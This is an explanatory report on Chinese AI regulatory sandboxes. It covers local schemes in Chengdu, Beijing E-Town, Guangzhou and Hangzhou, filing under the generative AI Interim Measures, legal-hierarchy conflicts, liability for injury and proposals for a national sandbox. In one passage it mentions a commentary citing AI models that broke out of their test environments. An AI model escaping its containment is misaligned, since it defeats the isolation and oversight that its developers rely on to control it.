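Companies in Chengdu can get support with testing at pilot-production platforms and proof-of-concept centres, which help them turn a laboratory design into something they can manufacture or sell. The city had 14 of these by July 2026, as 蔡 (2026) reported in *成都“人工智能+”行动方案出台，剑指2600亿产业目标*. In its AI plan, the city also lists 112 typical applications and promises first uses of new products in projects such as the Sichuan–Tibet railway. This is scenario opening, so a company still needs any permits the law requires.

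### Would one city's test count in another?

A company that passes a trial in E-Town may have to start again elsewhere. Yang Jinhui made this complaint in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), a commentary that the financial site CNFOL reposted on 24 August and credited to Economic Daily, a state newspaper. Yang argued that repeated trials raise costs and obstruct a national market, especially for AI products that can quickly reach users across the country. Some provinces have tried recognising each other's results, but Yang considered agreements between individual places inadequate.

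The commentary names no company that had to repeat a trial, and no product had publicly left E-Town's sandbox by then, so the problem was still mostly a prediction. The prediction is plausible because local schemes differ greatly. Yang credited Chengdu only with the principle of inclusive and prudent supervision, and contrasted E-Town with Guangzhou, which has a scheme for one-person companies.

| | Beijing E-Town | Guangzhou |
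|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application and review | Automatic, without an application |
| Length | Limited, no general figure reported | Usually one year |
| Supervision | Review of each show, live monitoring and safety officers | No site inspections except for complaints, special inspections or specific leads |
| Problems | Termination for a serious hazard | No penalty for a first violation |
| End | Joint verification, then an ordinary permit | No test of the product reported |

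Guangzhou's scheme is closer to Shanghai's list of minor violations that go unpunished than to a product trial, because a one-person company could spend a year in it without any official examining what it sells.

Yang proposed three remedies: national technical safety standards, national baseline rules for entry, operation and exit (with extra rules for each field), and exit certificates valid throughout the country. A national information platform would support the certificates.

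The technical standards would help least with the problem Yang described. The commentary opens with AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of their test environments, and later cites an industry standard for isolating AI agents and controlling their permissions. Both examples concern sandboxes in the engineering sense, which isolate software. Better isolation is useful, but it would not help Guangzhou decide whether to accept a certificate issued to a robot band in Beijing.

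Mutual recognition could save effort. If E-Town has already checked a robot's balance, emergency stop and content filter, a second city learns little by repeating the checks. But if every exit certificate counted equally, companies would have good reason to enter the easiest scheme, the danger Marcelin saw in the EU's national sandboxes. Recognition without baseline rules would probably spread lax tests faster than good ones, because a strict city would bear the burden of careful supervision while its companies could get the same certificate elsewhere.

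Even a careful trial can be weaker evidence of safety than its certificate suggests. Suppose a robot performs 30 times without an accident, and each show carries the same independent risk. If that risk were 10%, the chance of 30 clean shows would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. The trial would therefore be good evidence against a risk of 10% or more, but weak evidence against a risk of 2%, which would produce a clean record more than half the time. A second city needs to know the number of shows, their settings and any near misses, which a simple pass does not include.

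Cities could instead share the trial records and recognise only the results that still apply in the new location. Guangzhou might accept E-Town's tests of the robot itself but inspect the new venue, where the stage is smaller and the audience sits closer. This would be slower than automatic recognition, but it would keep one city's weak certificate from binding all the others. It would also require E-Town to publish or share much more than it has so far.

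A national regulator could avoid most of the problem by running the sandbox itself, as the market regulator does for special equipment. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced plans for sandboxes in individual sectors, along with transition periods and guidance for AI companies. Wang also promised faster AI legislation and regular reviews of how rules work, according to the Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026). The report gives no starting date for the sandboxes and does not specify who would run them or whether certificates from places such as E-Town would count.

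## What national generative AI rules leave to the cities

Beijing E-Town could set its own conditions for robot concerts because its management committee issues the permits. A city has much less to offer a company that wants to provide a chatbot to the public. The company must follow the Interim Measures, a departmental rule that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other national agencies issued in July 2023, and the national regulator makes the final decision on filing.

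### What the Interim Measures cover

Article 2 covers services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. How powerful a model is does not affect whether the measures apply.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This category is broad. *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* (Ding, 2025) lists chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing and mini programs among the services covered. A company submits a filing form and security assessment through the local cyberspace office, then provincial and central officials review the documents and test the model. Companies must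 go through this process before launch, so filing works much like a permit.

For the assessment, a 2024 technical document called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. A provider whose application calls a model that someone else has already filed has a lighter option, which is to register with the local cyberspace office instead.

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, cites a count of 2,579 registry entries by August 2024. Only 188 were for generative AI services, while 1,919 were for deep synthesis algorithms, which generate or alter media such as faces and voices.

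Article 3 commits the state to inclusive, prudent and graded supervision, but Article 16 leaves the graded rules to national departments. Article 55 of the State Council's business environment regulation, in force since 2020, gives cities a broader basis for leniency. It requires governments to supervise new technologies and industries inclusively and prudently, as Liu Quan (2022) explains in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*. It also requires them to ensure quality and safety. Liu warns that flexible supervision can become unpredictable, and recommends trials, open decision-making and stronger oversight of officials.

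### One chatbot, three tests

Hangzhou has no power to vary national law. Suppose a company there builds a chatbot that answers questions about renting a flat. It tests the chatbot on its own staff, then with 20 letting agencies, and finally with 500 residents.

| Test | Interim Measures | What the city could offer | What it could not waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Do not apply | Computing power, test data, a sealed technical environment | Privacy and copyright law |
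| Letting agencies | Probably do not apply if only agency staff use it | Advice, agreed limits on the trial, relief from city permits | The national definition of a public service |
| Residents | Apply | Help with documents, city data, relief from city permits | Assessment, filing, content rules and labels |

The company needs no exemption from the Interim Measures to run the first test, so a sandbox that allows the test gives it nothing. The company must still comply with the Personal Information Protection Law if it trains the chatbot on real leases with tenants' names in them.

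The second test is harder to classify because the measures do not define "the public" or set a minimum number of users. If agency staff use the chatbot to draft replies and check them before sending, the company has a good case that the measures do not apply. That argument no longer holds once an agency puts the chatbot on its website for tenants. The company would be responsible even if the agency ran the website, because companies that supply a service through a programming interface also count as providers under Article 22.

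A local sandbox could help by naming the 20 agencies, prohibiting public links and requiring logs. City officials could also tell the company that they consider the test private. But their opinion would not bind the Cyberspace Administration, so the company would do better to ask the provincial cyberspace office first.

Limiting the third test to 500 residents would make it safer, but they would still be members of the public. Officials would probably require assessment and filing, because users could ask the chatbot about housing policy or a rent protest as easily as about a deposit. If the company built its product on an already filed model, it might need only local registration, and that choice of model would save more time than admission to a sandbox.

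The city could promise leniency for minor violations, but national enforcement would continue. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the central internet regulator dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a national campaign.

### When local and national rules conflict

Hangzhou's legislature could try to pass a local regulation exempting trial chatbots with fewer than 1,000 users from filing. Wang and colleagues place local regulations and departmental rules on the same level of China's legal hierarchy, so neither automatically prevails.

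Article 106 of the Legislation Law covers cases where a local regulation and a departmental rule differ on the same matter and it is unclear which applies. The State Council gives an opinion. It can decide that the local regulation applies in that territory, but if it favours the departmental rule, it must ask the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to decide.

In theory, this puts Hangzhou in a fairly strong position, but the province's standing committee would have to approve the regulation first and could refuse. During a dispute, the company would be running an unfiled chatbot that the national regulator considered illegal, and few investors would accept that risk.

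Article 106 would not help Hangzhou if its regulation conflicted with a national law such as the Personal Information Protection Law, because a local regulation may not contradict a national law. A city government rule such as Chengdu's has the same rank as a departmental rule, but only the State Council settles conflicts between the two. E-Town's work plan ranks below both kinds of rule.

Such conflicts are unlikely at present. Wang and colleagues find that local AI regulations mostly repeat existing provisions and promote industry without adding legal norms. 瞭望 describes the new drafts as working within national laws and departmental rules.

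### Why a city cannot remove liability for injury

If the rental chatbot told a tenant that a faulty gas heater was safe and the tenant was poisoned, the city could choose not to fine the company over the sandbox trial, but it could not take away the tenant's right to sue. Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves basic civil institutions for national law, and the Civil Code governs compensation for injury.

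A consent form would not solve the company's problem either. Article 506 of the Civil Code invalidates contract terms that exclude liability for personal injury, or for property damage caused deliberately or through gross negligence. The company could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the heater's owner was responsible, and a court would decide.

Ding describes a copyright judgment in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI provider liable for what its service generated. The court found that the provider had failed to take reasonable care and owed compensation, and it drew on the Interim Measures to decide what reasonable care involved. So even if a sandbox excused a company from a duty such as running a complaints channel, a court might still hold the lack of one against the company.

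Lawyers and local legislators interviewed by 瞭望 wanted national law to settle how responsibility is divided between the provider of an AI service, the business that deploys it and the user. Until it does, a city can make compensation more reliable by admitting to its sandbox only companies with insurance or money set aside for claims. This would raise the cost of entry, especially for small companies, but an injured tenant would be less likely to win a case and then find that the company cannot pay.

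### Asking the centre for permission

Beijing's city government recognised the limits of its power in its May 2023 measures on general-purpose AI, which it issued while the Interim Measures were still a draft. It promised to seek national support for a trial of inclusive and prudent supervision in the core of Zhongguancun, the city's main technology district, and to give companies regular help with security assessments and algorithm filing.

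Beijing's request is good evidence that the city did not think it could relax national supervision by itself. There is no clear public evidence that the central government agreed or that any company in Zhongguancun received an exemption. The city's offer of help did not need the central government's consent, and it is the part other cities could copy most easily.

Ding explains that operators of driverless vehicles could get local pilot plates but could not convert them into permanent operating licences, because national traffic law is written for human drivers. A chatbot company that passes a local trial, by contrast, can apply for filing, but the trial does not replace any part of the national review.

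### National support for sandboxes in 2026

The central government has begun to endorse sandboxes more openly. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls for exploring "sandbox supervision" and "triggered supervision" (触发式监管) of emerging industries. In June, the head of a state research institute, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, recommended both for AI, according to Zhu Yanran's *中国加紧筹建世界人工智能合作组织，密集开展政策部署* (2026). Yu wanted them to give young AI companies room to make and correct mistakes.

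In *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026) explain how sandboxes and triggered supervision could work for electric vehicles. A sandbox is for technology whose risks are still unknown, such as advanced self-driving, and limits the test's area, length and number of vehicles. Triggered supervision is for mature products. Regulators monitor accidents, complaints, defects and infringements, and intervene only when one of these figures passes a set threshold. Their response escalates from a warning to a recall or a penalty.

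This is harder to apply to chatbots. A car crash is easy to count, but a tenant who loses a deposit after bad advice may never realise that the chatbot was wrong. If regulators rely on complaints, a chatbot that misleads people convincingly could stay below the threshold for a long time. Huang and Qin acknowledge that more research is needed to check whether their conclusions apply to AI.

In October, *关于推动科技创新和产业创新深度融合的意见* (2026), a policy document from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, also called for sandbox supervision of new technologies. It proposed trials of easier market access and a system that lets companies enter a market by promising to meet its conditions. None of this gives a particular city the power to waive filing.

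The market regulator announced a sandbox for vehicle safety with four other departments in April 2022, as Zhang Guangwei notes, before its sandbox for special equipment. The sandboxes for individual sectors that the National Development and Reform Commission announced in November 2026 could follow the same model.

The same announcement asked developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, the Phoenix AI Research Institute reported. National policy is becoming stricter in other ways too. A State Council meeting on 29 June called for better rules on testing and certification, and Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets the meeting as preparation for controls on model releases. On 16 October, another State Council meeting asked for measures that vary by industry, category and level of risk, according to Zhang Rui's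 *再提“人工智能+”！* (2026). Graded rules could reduce the need for sandboxes if they make filing easier for low-risk services, but mandatory tests before release would leave cities with even fewer rules they could relax.

The rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft proposed a national sandbox platform where providers could develop and safety-test their products. The draft used the word 沙箱, the usual term for a sealed technical environment, and did not offer participants relief from any rule. It is unclear whether the final rules kept the platform.

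A national AI law could give sandboxes a firmer basis. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on the law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In May, the National Development and Reform Commission still described its work as research, but by July it was promising to speed up the law. It repeated the promise in November, but the announcements give no adoption date or wording for a sandbox clause.

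### Proposals for a national sandbox

Scholars have proposed their own designs to fill some of the gap. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published a Model Law in August 2023. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, organised the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). DigiChina, a Stanford University project, introduces it as an unofficial scholars' draft, so it shows what some experts wanted rather than government policy.

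Article 56 would require a national AI authority to set up a testing mechanism and publish the conditions for taking part, how tests work, participants' obligations, and any reduction in their liability. This is firmer than Shanghai's instruction to "explore" sandboxes. Article 55 adds a list of minor violations that officials would not punish, much like Shanghai's list.

The Model Law would also change the rules that apply outside the sandbox. Products on a negative list would need a permit, even for research and development, and the authority would normally have 45 days to decide after accepting an application. Providers of other products would file within ten working days after launch. The company could therefore offer its rental chatbot to residents before filing if the chatbot was not on the list. If it was on the list, the company would need a permit even for the first test with its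 own staff, which the Interim Measures do not currently cover.

Wang and colleagues consider the Model Law centralised and precautionary, in contrast to a rival scholarly draft with more flexible tiers of risk management. The Model Law is also fairly strict on compensation. Article 66 would make a company that neglected its duties pay for the harm its AI caused unless it could prove it was not at fault. It is unclear whether the "liability reduction" in Article 56 would extend to such claims or only to government penalties.

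Luo and Hong, the scholars who want the National People's Congress or a national AI law to authorise exemptions, propose a more detailed design. They would admit projects that are really innovative, are mature enough to test, pose risks that need regulating, serve the public interest and are intended for the Chinese market. Small companies would get some preference. Under their limits on exemptions, the rental chatbot's trial could last three months, cover only questions about leases, and include only adult volunteers who know they are in a trial.

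Participants would disclose information throughout the test. When they left, they would handle the personal data they had collected and write a report with the regulator. These conditions are much more precise than a general promise of tolerance. They could also cover filing if the national government authorised it.

Zhang Guangwei focuses on incentives to join a sandbox and on how products leave it. The EU's AI Act spares sandbox participants from administrative fines if they follow the sandbox's terms and the authority's guidance, but they remain liable to third parties. Zhang worries that this liability could discourage developers from joining, and proposes temporary exemptions for Chinese participants, along with guidance, test facilities and easier permission to use data. At the end of the sandbox period, an independent body would evaluate the product, and the regulator would approve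 it, with or without changes, or refuse it.

Exempting developers from paying compensation would shift the cost of a failed experiment to the person it injured. Zhang's concern about liability is understandable, but insurance or a shared compensation fund would reduce the developer's risk while still compensating that person. The EU's separation of fines from compensation therefore seems a better starting point for China than a broader exemption.

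### The case against exemptions

Zhang Guangwei also gives some arguments against generous sandboxes. A company may join mainly to avoid regulation, and its costs are then lower than those of competitors that have paid for full compliance. If officials choose participants privately, companies have reason to seek favours from them. Published criteria and independent evaluation would help prevent this, but they would not remove the cost advantage.

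Local governments may also be poor judges of how much leniency is safe. *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, an administrative law study of inclusive and prudent supervision, finds that local governments often struggle to balance inclusiveness and prudence under pressure to promote development. A city gains jobs and tax revenue if a chatbot company succeeds, while many of the people its product misleads may live elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep filing decisions at the national level, at least for services available nationwide.

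Supporters can reply that, under the current rules, small companies may spend months on a filing designed for much larger services, and that regulators learn little about products that never reach users. This argument is stronger for paperwork and timing than for the security tests, because a trial with 500 residents is unlikely to reveal the rare but dangerous answers that a bank of 2,000 hostile questions was designed to find.
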